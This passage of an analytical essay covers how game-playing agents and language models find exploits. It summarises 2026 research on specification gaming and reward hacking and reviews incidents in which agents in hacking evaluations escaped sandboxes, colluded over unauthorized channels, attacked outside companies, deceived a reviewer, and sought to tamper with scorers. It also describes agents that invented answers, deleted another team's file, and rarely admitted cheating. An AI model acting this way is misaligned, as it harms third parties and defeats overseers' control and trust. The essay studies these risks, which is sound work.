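Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The agents could still use these exploits because the researchers had an outdated version of the game. Nobody had told the agents about them, so this is good evidence that a modest search can find some of what skilled testers find. The researchers mention no exploit that the testers had missed, so the result doesn't show that the search can find more than testers do.

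All of these strategies take advantage of the goalie's behavior, which is part of the game's logic, and none of them corrupts memory. Some are exploits because the designers meant the goalie to stop such shots more often. The method can't tell these apart from shots that the designers are happy to see succeed, so a person has to review the list.

The researchers withheld rewards to make each strategy differ from all earlier ones, but their rule for doing this also had gaps. Some agents learned to score without shooting, and the software at first did not record this because it recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot. Another agent shot from two different positions, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 meters from the average position, so later agents could still earn a reward for copying those shots.

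In its eighth round, each search also found a strategy that the other never found, although both used the same method on the same game. If developers repair the goalie and a new search no longer finds the old exploit, the repair may have worked or the search may have missed the exploit by chance. Replaying the old agent doesn't show which happened, because a slight change in the goalie can make the agent fail without removing the weakness. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that testers still have to try the exploit by hand.

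EA's earlier work tested agents on faults that researchers had planted. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small level in which one wall had no collision detection. A scripted bot followed its map of walkable routes and never went through the wall, but trained agents learned to do so. In a similar level, the agents' positions revealed all five places where a player could get stuck. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that the agents' lack of preconceptions about how people should play a game is an advantage. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), EA has also used reinforcement learning for difficult navigation in Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space, while leaving other behavior to scripted bots.

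### Language models as speedrunners

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine games, including platform, racing and role-playing games. Several of the researchers work at Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems.

The benchmark has two main settings. In the online setting, the model looks at the screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions, as a player would. In the offline setting, it writes a list of inputs for the whole run. Software replays the list and reports how many frames the run took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. The model then edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 turns. It may start from nothing or from an existing run, usually a slow one. The offline setting resembles making a tool-assisted speedrun, except that the model doesn't need to see the game.

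Online, the models were slow. In Pokémon Blue, the goal was to win the first badge by beating a gym leader. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes, GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 frames, and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record holder took about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. That record comes from a category that bans glitches, so the human was faster because of much more efficient play, not exploits.

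The models then tried to improve Claude's run offline. Judging by the human record, about three quarters of the run's frames were unnecessary, but no model shortened it by more than 1 percent. Long runs are hard to edit because one bad change can ruin everything after it. If a model removes a pause near the beginning, every later button press arrives early, and the character may walk into a wall or lose a battle.

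The models did much better on short levels, but their results depended heavily on how they started and how often they could test their ideas. In the standard version, a model gets one trial per turn, while in another version it can test up to 200 lists of inputs before choosing one to submit. The table shows how many frames four models needed to finish the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game. The existing run took 9,498 frames.

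| Model | From the existing run, one trial per turn | From the existing run, up to 200 trials per turn | From nothing, one trial per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,847 | 1,918 |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 1,930 | 2,432 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 2,009 | 1,980 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,228 | Did not finish |

When the models started from a bad existing run and had one trial per turn, they made only small changes and the run stayed bad. With more trials, all four found better runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7 percent of the human record. But three of the four did roughly as well starting from nothing with far fewer trials. The existing run helped only GLM 5.2, which couldn't finish the level without it.

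The order of the models also reversed. GLM 5.2 was the best of the four at improving the existing run with one trial per turn, and the worst with 200 trials per turn. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the reversal suggests that ranking agents' ability to search from a single setup can be misleading.

In the first level of Super Mario Land, which lasts less than 40 seconds, GLM 5.2 came within 3 percent of the human record after testing about 220,000 lists of inputs over 114 hours. Without the extra trials, it had needed more than twice as many frames. 200 turns of 200 trials would allow only 40,000 tests, and in an earlier preprint Fujinuma and colleagues describe the number of trials per turn as unlimited.

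In one experiment, GPT-5.6-sol started from a much better run, an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of the whole of Super Mario Bros. After 200 turns, it returned one that was three frames, or a twentieth of a second, faster. Fujinuma and colleagues call the original near-optimal, which seems generous, because it dates from 2003 and players had already found many seconds to save and replaced it with faster runs. TASVideos timed it at 5:15.65, and the current human record is about 21 seconds shorter, although human runners start the clock later. Combining two other tool-assisted runs worked better, saving 26 frames compared with the faster of the two.

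### Whether familiarity with a game helps

A language model's training data may include a famous game's routes and glitches. To see how much this matters, Fujinuma and colleagues compared Pokémon Blue with Tuxemon, a little-known open-source game of the same kind. In both, the models tried to improve an existing run to the first gym.

The results changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier preprint, Fujinuma and colleagues reported a best improvement of 24.4 percent on Pokémon and 5.9 percent on Tuxemon, which suggested that familiarity with the game helped a lot. Kimi K3 made the 24.4 percent gain, mainly because it stopped losing a battle at the gym. In the October 2026 version, no model gains more than 1 percent on Pokémon, while GLM 5.3 gains 6.9 percent on Tuxemon and Grok 4.6 gains 5.9 percent.

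This doesn't show that unfamiliar games are easier. Four of the ten models never produced a run that reached the Tuxemon gym, while all ten produced at least a slightly faster run on Pokémon. The starting runs also differed, and one may have been easier to improve. Fujinuma and colleagues found almost no relation between models' results on the two games (a rank correlation of −0.18). They conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one. But every gain on Pokémon was below 1 percent, so the ranking there may be mostly chance.

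### Speed is a poor measure of glitch discovery

Fujinuma and colleagues say their benchmark tests discovery, among other abilities, and mention the code-execution fault that players found in Super Mario Bros. after forty years. But the benchmark scores runs by counting frames, so a model can do well without discovering anything if it runs through a level without stopping. This accounts for much of the difference between a slow run and a fast one. A model could also stumble on a serious glitch and get no credit for it. If Mario slips into a wall and dies there, the offline software reports a failed run, although a glitch hunter would want to know how he got into the wall.

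In the racing game Mario Kart 64, the human record on the benchmark's track uses a shortcut that skips most of the course. No model used the shortcut, even though it was public knowledge, and none finished the course without an existing run to start from. Models tend to stay close to the run they start from, so their failure to use the shortcut may reflect the setup more than their ability to find it.

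No model beat a human record in any of the games, but the models tested were from August 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since appeared. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, reports that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft in just over a day for about $520, writing 2,783 programs along the way. Their task was to finish the game, with no reward for speed or for finding exploits, so the result can't be compared with SpeedrunBench. But it suggests that the benchmark's results on long games may already be out of date.

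### Random button presses in Celeste

Cook and colleagues studied glitches more directly, with a much simpler search program. They used a practice version of Celeste Classic that teaches players speedrunning tricks, including the jump through deadly spikes from below. Their program generated random lists of inputs, played each one from the start of a test level, and scored the result. It rediscovered the spike jump after a short series of runs.

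The program had no information about the game and did not learn from its failures. It pressed buttons only on every fifth frame. The console has six buttons, so there are 64 possible combinations for each input and almost 17 million sequences of four inputs. If only one sequence had worked, random search would have been very unlikely to find it so soon, so there must be many that perform the jump. The researchers also made the search much easier by choosing a level where the trick was useful and resetting the game to it every time.

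Random inputs can find glitches, but the way researchers set up games helps explain why game-playing agents don't report glitches more often. Researchers restrict agents' actions, make them act too seldom for frame-perfect tricks, and often replace the game itself. Agents in the Pac-Man competitions of the 2010s played a researcher's copy of the game, so they could never reach the level where a famous bug breaks the original. The best programs for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, plan the boxes' movements and leave out most of the player's. This is a sensible way to solve the puzzles, but it removes the part of the game where a movement glitch would be.

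The purpose of the research matters too. Cook and colleagues explain that researchers usually want an agent to be a realistic opponent, imitate an average player, or compete with good players. These researchers expect the agent to avoid strange behavior, and sometimes change it to make sure it does.

Cook and colleagues also point out that rediscovering a known glitch is different from hunting for new ones. In their test, they already knew that the spikes could be crossed and roughly what success would look like. To find a second way across, they would have to stop the program from using the first, which is hard because the same jump can appear with different timings or among useless extra button presses. Fuchs and colleagues had the same problem in NHL 26, where they could describe most strategies well enough by the type of shot and its position, but few glitches are so easy to describe.

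One alternative is to reward only runs faster than the known trick. Another is to build levels that nobody knows how to finish, so that any success must involve something new. Even then, a search that keeps only immediate successes will discard any glitch whose use only becomes clear later.

### What makes a search effective

The number of trials had the clearest effect in SpeedrunBench, and the standard benchmark allows only 200. Tool-assisted speedrunners used thousands of retries on each of the main Super Mario World runs. A retry can be very short, but the gap still suggests that the benchmark stops long before a serious human search would. The models' poor results on long games are therefore weak evidence about what they could do with more time.

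More trials don't help much in finding exploits if they all test the same idea. Ordinary training in NHL 26 kept producing the same two shots, but withholding the reward for those shots produced eight more strategies in ten rounds. Starting from nothing had a similar benefit in SuperTux. A large number of runs that all end the same way is therefore weak evidence about whether an environment is exploitable.

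The evidence on prior knowledge is less clear. The hockey agents and the random program in Celeste had none and still found known exploits, but in both cases success was easy to recognize and took fairly few steps to reach. Code execution in Super Mario Bros. took experts who understood the console's hardware, and random button presses seem very unlikely to achieve it. Knowledge probably matters most when finding an exploit takes several steps that bring no reward. SpeedrunBench doesn't test this well, because its score gives models little reason to investigate anything that doesn't save time.

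Only some exploits need fine control. Acting on every fifth frame was enough for the spike jump and for beating the goalie, but many tricks in tool-assisted runs would be impossible at that rate. SpeedrunBench's offline setting allows a different input on every frame, but the models, unlike tool-assisted speedrunners, get very little information about the effects of their inputs.

Neither study's agents had all these advantages. The hockey agents had plenty of practice and a reason to try new things, but no knowledge of games and only coarse control. The language models had precise control and some knowledge, but usually few trials and no reward for novelty. The results are therefore better read as a lower limit on what a capable agent could find than as an estimate.

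## Cheating and breaches in tests of language-model agents

In the work on NHL 26 and SpeedrunBench, researchers wanted their agents to find exploits or shortcuts. In most tests of language models, evaluators don't want this and call it cheating. Several groups have measured how often agents cheat. In July and August 2026, four organizations also disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people outside the test.

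### How often agents cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to complete a set of small tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. The researchers tell the model that the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. The model cheats if it invents an answer instead of reporting that the file is empty. In another setting, a model that records sales can reach its quota only by logging an invalid one. Two more use programming problems in which one of the tests requires a wrong result.

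Every model cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The study also compared four pairs of open models to see what makes cheating more common. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model cheated more in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

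Part of this increase may come from the models becoming more able, since some of the less trained models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Similarly, weak NetHack agents died before they could reach the faulty Oracle check.

Instructions reduced cheating more in some tests than in others. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of invented answers fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. Forbidding the specific exploit almost eliminated false sales but made less difference in the programming problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people who deploy a model can't forbid exploits they haven't thought of. Game developers have the same difficulty with sequence breaks.

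Most of these settings involve reward misspecification, because they had no safeguard meant to stop the model from writing a false answer. The researchers made the exploits easy so that weaker models could use them. The rates therefore measure how readily models exploit flawed scoring, and are only weak evidence of how well they find flaws.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, examines how models pick up such habits. Its four "vulnerability games" are training environments that each contain a loophole. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that resembled tests, to overstate how likely their answers were to be right, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to change a score field they could access. The last of these is a breach of the harness. In some cases the models' ordinary performance stayed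 the same or improved, so a researcher who looked only at that would have missed the exploits, as happened at first with the StarCraft II agents. The habits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but they did pass to models trained on the output of a model that had learned them.

The most recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 percent for its GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released around the same time, in 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

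Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tricks that raise a score. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

A model would also average 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose environment resembles that one scenario would see a much higher rate of cheating than the average.

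The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often some older models try to cheat in tests of hacking skill. It gives them cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and uses an automated monitor to look for attempts to go beyond it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists the rates of such attempts over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Many of these attempts may have failed, and the monitor probably missed others. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time when researchers asked them about it.

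### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these figures describe agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how agents behave when they can see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

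Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record but not the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

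When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and many agents gave this as their reason. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, so permission can't fully explain the cheating. A cheat also shows other agents a method that works when every honest solution has failed. The credits glitch in Super Mario World spread in a similar way after specialists published it.

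Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

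Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts.

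### The breaches of July and August 2026

The agents in these studies could do little damage, but the four organizations that disclosed breaches were testing how well models can hack. Such tests are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Evaluators usually switch off some safeguards, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

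| Disclosed by | Safeguards | What the agents had been told | Outcome | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refusals reduced; product filters and monitoring off | To exploit the software in their task | Entered Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own | Broken |
| Anthropic | Product filters and monitoring off; safety training kept | That they were in a simulation with no internet access | Entered three organizations' systems | Left open by mistake |
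| AISI | Developers' filters off | Nothing about avoiding real targets | Tried to deceive people and plant harmful code | Left open on purpose |
| Meta | Apparently reduced | Unclear | Entered one company's systems | Left open by mistake |

OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet (OpenAI, 2026), but they got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the benchmark.

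The breach involved about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to a Hugging Face count cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized channel to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. This resembles what Vaid found, except that these agents had to create their shared record themselves.

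Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

The agents also misunderstood the scoring. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had found a general way to obtain flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, so they spent days looking for ways to make their answers seem legitimate. They broke into another company, Hugging Face, to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Unlike speedrunners who take advantage of a check that designers forgot to write, the agents didn't know this one was missing.

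OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the same day that another unreleased model had left its sandbox. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covers two further cases that OpenAI disclosed in August.

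OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

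The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company's systems, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, in which case its plan would be unacceptable, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Its harmful code ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, an internal prototype, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that differed in many other ways.

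AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

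The prompts in some of AISI's runs contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. The 10 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In a case resembling Anthropic's, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside company during another capture-the-flag test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both cases to configuration errors. According to Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), Meta's spokesperson blamed a mistake by Irregular, the same company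 that Anthropic used. In a letter to Meta, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorizes weaker safeguards for such tests.

### Broken and absent boundaries

Of the four cases in the table, only OpenAI's shows agents defeating a sandbox meant to contain them. It is strong evidence that a determined group of agents can do this, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and its flaws were unknown. News reports often treated the four cases as the same kind of event. For example, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) has a misleading headline, because Claude reached the internet by an open path.

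The other three cases show how agents behave when nothing stops them from leaving the test, but they provide almost no evidence of how strong sandboxes are. AISI saw no attempt to break out of its sandbox or attack its own systems in those runs. Anthropic and Meta assumed that their models were offline, much as the designers of hide-and-seek assumed that hiders would stay inside an arena that had no boundary.

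A missing boundary can still lead to serious harm, and mistakes of this kind may be more common than unknown software flaws. Two of these four organizations made such a mistake while working with the same contractor, and neither noticed at the time. AISI also describes an earlier test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model in that test ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which were secure enough to keep it out.

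### Whether the agents went rogue

Much of the coverage used the phrase "went rogue", including Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* applies it to AISI's case. Some experts rejected this description. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward as saying of the OpenAI model, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, agreed. On this reading, OpenAI asked for answers to a hacking test, and the agents got them by cheating.

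Woodward and Stamos are right that the agents were trying to do well on the test. Greenblatt reports that they most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But OpenAI had asked them to exploit the software in their tasks, not to attack Hugging Face. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, includes the objection that OpenAI could not have authorized an attack on another company even if it had wanted to.

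The agents' reasoning also counts against the idea that they were just following instructions. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, then did it anyway. Others refused to take part because they thought it was unethical. If the instructions had called for the attack, these agents would have had little reason to object. A few also abandoned their own tasks to gather access and passwords for the group, which is harder to explain as doing what OpenAI asked.

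The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. A genie grants a wish, but in a way that the person making it would never have accepted. This term fits better than "rogue", which is misleading if it suggests that the agents had plans unrelated to their work.

Woodward's reading is more convincing for Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic had told its models that everything they could reach was simulated. In July, the company called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's goals or values). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.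 AISI's case is less clear, because AISI does not know how far the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real.

### Ability and tendency

An agent breaches a sandbox on its own initiative only if it has both the ability and the inclination to do so. Tests often measure just one of these. In a test reported in April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a restricted environment, and it succeeded, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). This shows that the model was able to escape, but not whether it would have tried without the instruction.

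Language models are quickly getting better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one hacking test, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more. But a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats, even if it doesn't try to cheat more often.

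The same model can also behave very differently in different conditions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions, neither of which the agents in the incident had.

Anthropic studied the effect of training more directly by further training a model on 80 environments from its real training program that were open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Since the trained model and the original presumably had similar abilities, most of the difference between them must have been in their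 tendency to misbehave.

When Anthropic reviewed its training program in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as exploitable scores and broken tasks. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to its research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and the training rewarded them for it. Training in an exploitable environment can therefore make an agent more inclined to exploit later ones.

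It is unclear how well cheating on ordinary tasks predicts more serious breaches. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have corrected the problem in between, or a model may behave well on everyday work but badly in a hacking exercise. Running both tests on the same version would help settle this.

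## How readily a capable agent would breach an environment's rules

The cases so far range from a player climbing a wall in Metroid Prime to AI agents breaking into a real company. The searchers' access and effort varied widely, as the table shows.

| Environment | Searcher | Access | Search effort | Time to discovery | Layer reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metroid Prime | Players | Controller | Ordinary play and experiments | 2 months after release | Game logic |
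| Ocarina of Time (code execution) | Players | Controller, plus tools for inspecting memory | A large community, on and off | 21 years after release, a month after noticing a strange door | Memory |
| Super Mario World (credits) | Tool-assisted players | Emulator with saved states | 45,875 retries for a version that worked on a console | About 22 years after release | Memory |
| Super Mario Bros. (disk version) | A few specialists | Emulators and knowledge of the hardware | Most of a year on one fault | 40 years after release | Memory |
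| NetHack (Oracle task) | Trained agent | Screen, messages, statistics | Full training runs with an added reward | 3 years after the harness came out | Harness |
| NetHack 5.0.0 | OpenAI model and its user | Source code | A few hours | About 3 months after release | Program beneath the rules |
| Hide-and-seek | Trained agents | Simulated bodies | About 380 million games | Late in training | Engine |
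| StarCraft II | Trained agents | Commands to units | Little | First experiments | Harness |
| Doom world model | Trained agent | The simulator's internal state | Evolutionary search | Early experiments | Engine (learned) |
| NHL 26 | Trained agents | A person's controls, every fifth frame | 14 hours on one PC | Ten strategies in that time | Game logic |
| SpeedrunBench | Language models | Lists of inputs | Usually 200 turns | None reported | None |
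| ExploitGym | About 1,200 OpenAI agents | Hacking tools, no direct internet access | Two and a half days for the main attack | Four hours for a way around the tasks | Sandbox |
| AISI's hacking exercise | Seven models | Hacking tools, open internet | 122 runs | 10 runs went out of scope | None broken, since the way out was open |

All the searchers who reached memory, or the program beneath NetHack's rules, could inspect the program or read its code. The trained agents, most of which could do neither, got no further than the engine and the harness. Thirteen hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a memory fault usually brings no reward until someone understands how to use it.

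### The argument from speedrunning

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that speedrunning gives a good sense of what a capable system could do to the rules around it. A program can work perfectly in normal use and still fail when someone steers it toward the states most likely to contain bugs. Speedrunners are ordinary people working in groups, so a more capable searcher should do at least as well. The argument has three premises:

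1. Well-searched games nearly always yield exploits.
2. Capable agents search at least as well as speedrunners.
3. Test environments resemble games.

If all three are true, a capable agent that searches a test environment will nearly always find an exploit in it.

One objection to the claim about games is that famous games are a biased sample. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) examines 237 known glitches in four games, all among the most famous ever made. It cites earlier work that categorized 751 glitches in 155 games, nearly five per game, but a list of glitches can't show how many games have none.

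Relying on famous games does little to weaken the argument, because the premise is only about games that many people have searched. It would matter if famous games were also unusually buggy, but there is no obvious reason they should be. The more serious bias is that people write about games because of their exploits. A fair test would choose games by the number of recorded runs, before looking at how those runs were done, and then count how many have known exploits. Without such a test, the premise is very plausible for small breaches in rich games but much less certain for full control of the program. For example, after forty years, the cartridge version of Super Mario Bros. still has no known method of code execution that doesn't involve swapping cartridges.

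Decades of speedrunning can include surprisingly little systematic searching for glitches. This weakens the usual objection to comparing agents with speedrunners, which is that runners had decades, good tools and each other's notes. Forward and colleagues report that glitch hunters don't typically use two standard methods for finding bugs: fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what inputs would reach each part of it. Hunters instead study how the game works, try to recreate isolated reports, or repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. In The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker, players suspected that they could get past a certain barrier, but it took years before someone did so by accident, and more years before anyone could repeat it.

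Agents can also fit a lot of work into a short time. If all 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had worked throughout its two and a half days, they would have put in 42,000 hours, or about 21 years of full-time work for one person. The real figure must be lower, and the agents probably spent many of those hours repeating the same ideas, as most of the first training runs in NHL 26 did. Even so, having days rather than decades is not much of an obstacle to a large group of agents. Agents can also share notes, and a language model may have read the speedrunners' notes during training.

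Another objection is that speedrunners rely on knowledge from outside the game, which an agent inside it would lack. The hide-and-seek agents and NetHack's Oracle agent found exploits without it, so such knowledge isn't always necessary. It seems to matter a great deal for memory faults, but a language model testing software can often read the code.

The best evidence against the premise comes from SpeedrunBench, where no model beat a human record. However, the models had few trials and no reward for novelty. Agents already seem to match or beat most glitch hunters when they can read code, but nobody has shown that they can do this in a long game using only the controller.

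One objection to comparing games with test environments is that old consoles lacked the memory protection of most modern computers. This difference matters, because even the crude protection of a cartridge that the game can't overwrite has held so far in Super Mario Bros.

But memory protection doesn't prevent most of the faults that speedrunners use. Forward and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the glitches they studied to errors of "time and state", in which the game does things in the wrong order or fails to update its stored information. The most common error in this group was incomplete cleanup. In Super Mario Bros., for example, if Mario dies while climbing a vine in one level, he may restart the level still climbing a vine that isn't there.

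Another kind of error occurs when a program checks something and then acts on the result after the situation has changed. In Super Mario 64, a character challenges Mario to race to a flagpole. If Mario is in the air when the race should begin, the game waits for him to land before it starts the clock, so a player who uses a series of cannons to fly to the flagpole finishes in zero seconds.

The same mistake could occur in a harness that times an agent, even on a computer with perfect memory protection. Cleanup of test environments can also be incomplete. In AISI's exercise, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

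Test environments are also harder to exploit in some ways. Evaluators can fix flaws in them, which isn't possible with a game already on a cartridge. A speedrunner can practice on a private copy for years, but an agent in a monitored test may have to make its attempts where someone can see them. Sandboxes also often rely on software that security experts have attacked for years. But a harness written for one experiment may have been tested far less than a commercial game. The argument from speedrunning is therefore strong for game logic and fairly strong for harnesses, but for sandboxes, evidence from actual sandboxes is much more useful.

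### Three conditions for a breach

Even if an agent can find exploits, it may not commit a breach. An exploit has to exist, the agent has to find it, and the agent has to use it:

P(breach) = P(exploit exists) × P(agent finds it, if it exists) × P(agent uses it, if found).

Suppose these chances are 90 percent, 50 percent and 2 percent for a single run. The chance of a breach in that run is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or just under 1 percent. But evaluators usually run an environment many times, and the exploit is either present in all of the runs or absent from all of them. If it is present, each run has a 1 percent chance of a breach, so at least one breach in 1,000 independent runs is almost certain. Since the exploit has a 90 percent chance of existing, the chance of at least one breach across those runs is also about 90 percent.

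For trained agents, finding an exploit is nearly the same as using it, because training makes any behavior that earns reward more likely. A language model, however, can notice an exploit and decline to use it, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they refused to attack Hugging Face. A model's willingness to use exploits also affects how hard it looks for them. An agent that believes its task is impossible has more reason to search for another way.

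### The chance of finding an exploit

If a searcher finds usable exploits at an average rate of λ per hour and works for T hours, the chance of finding at least one is

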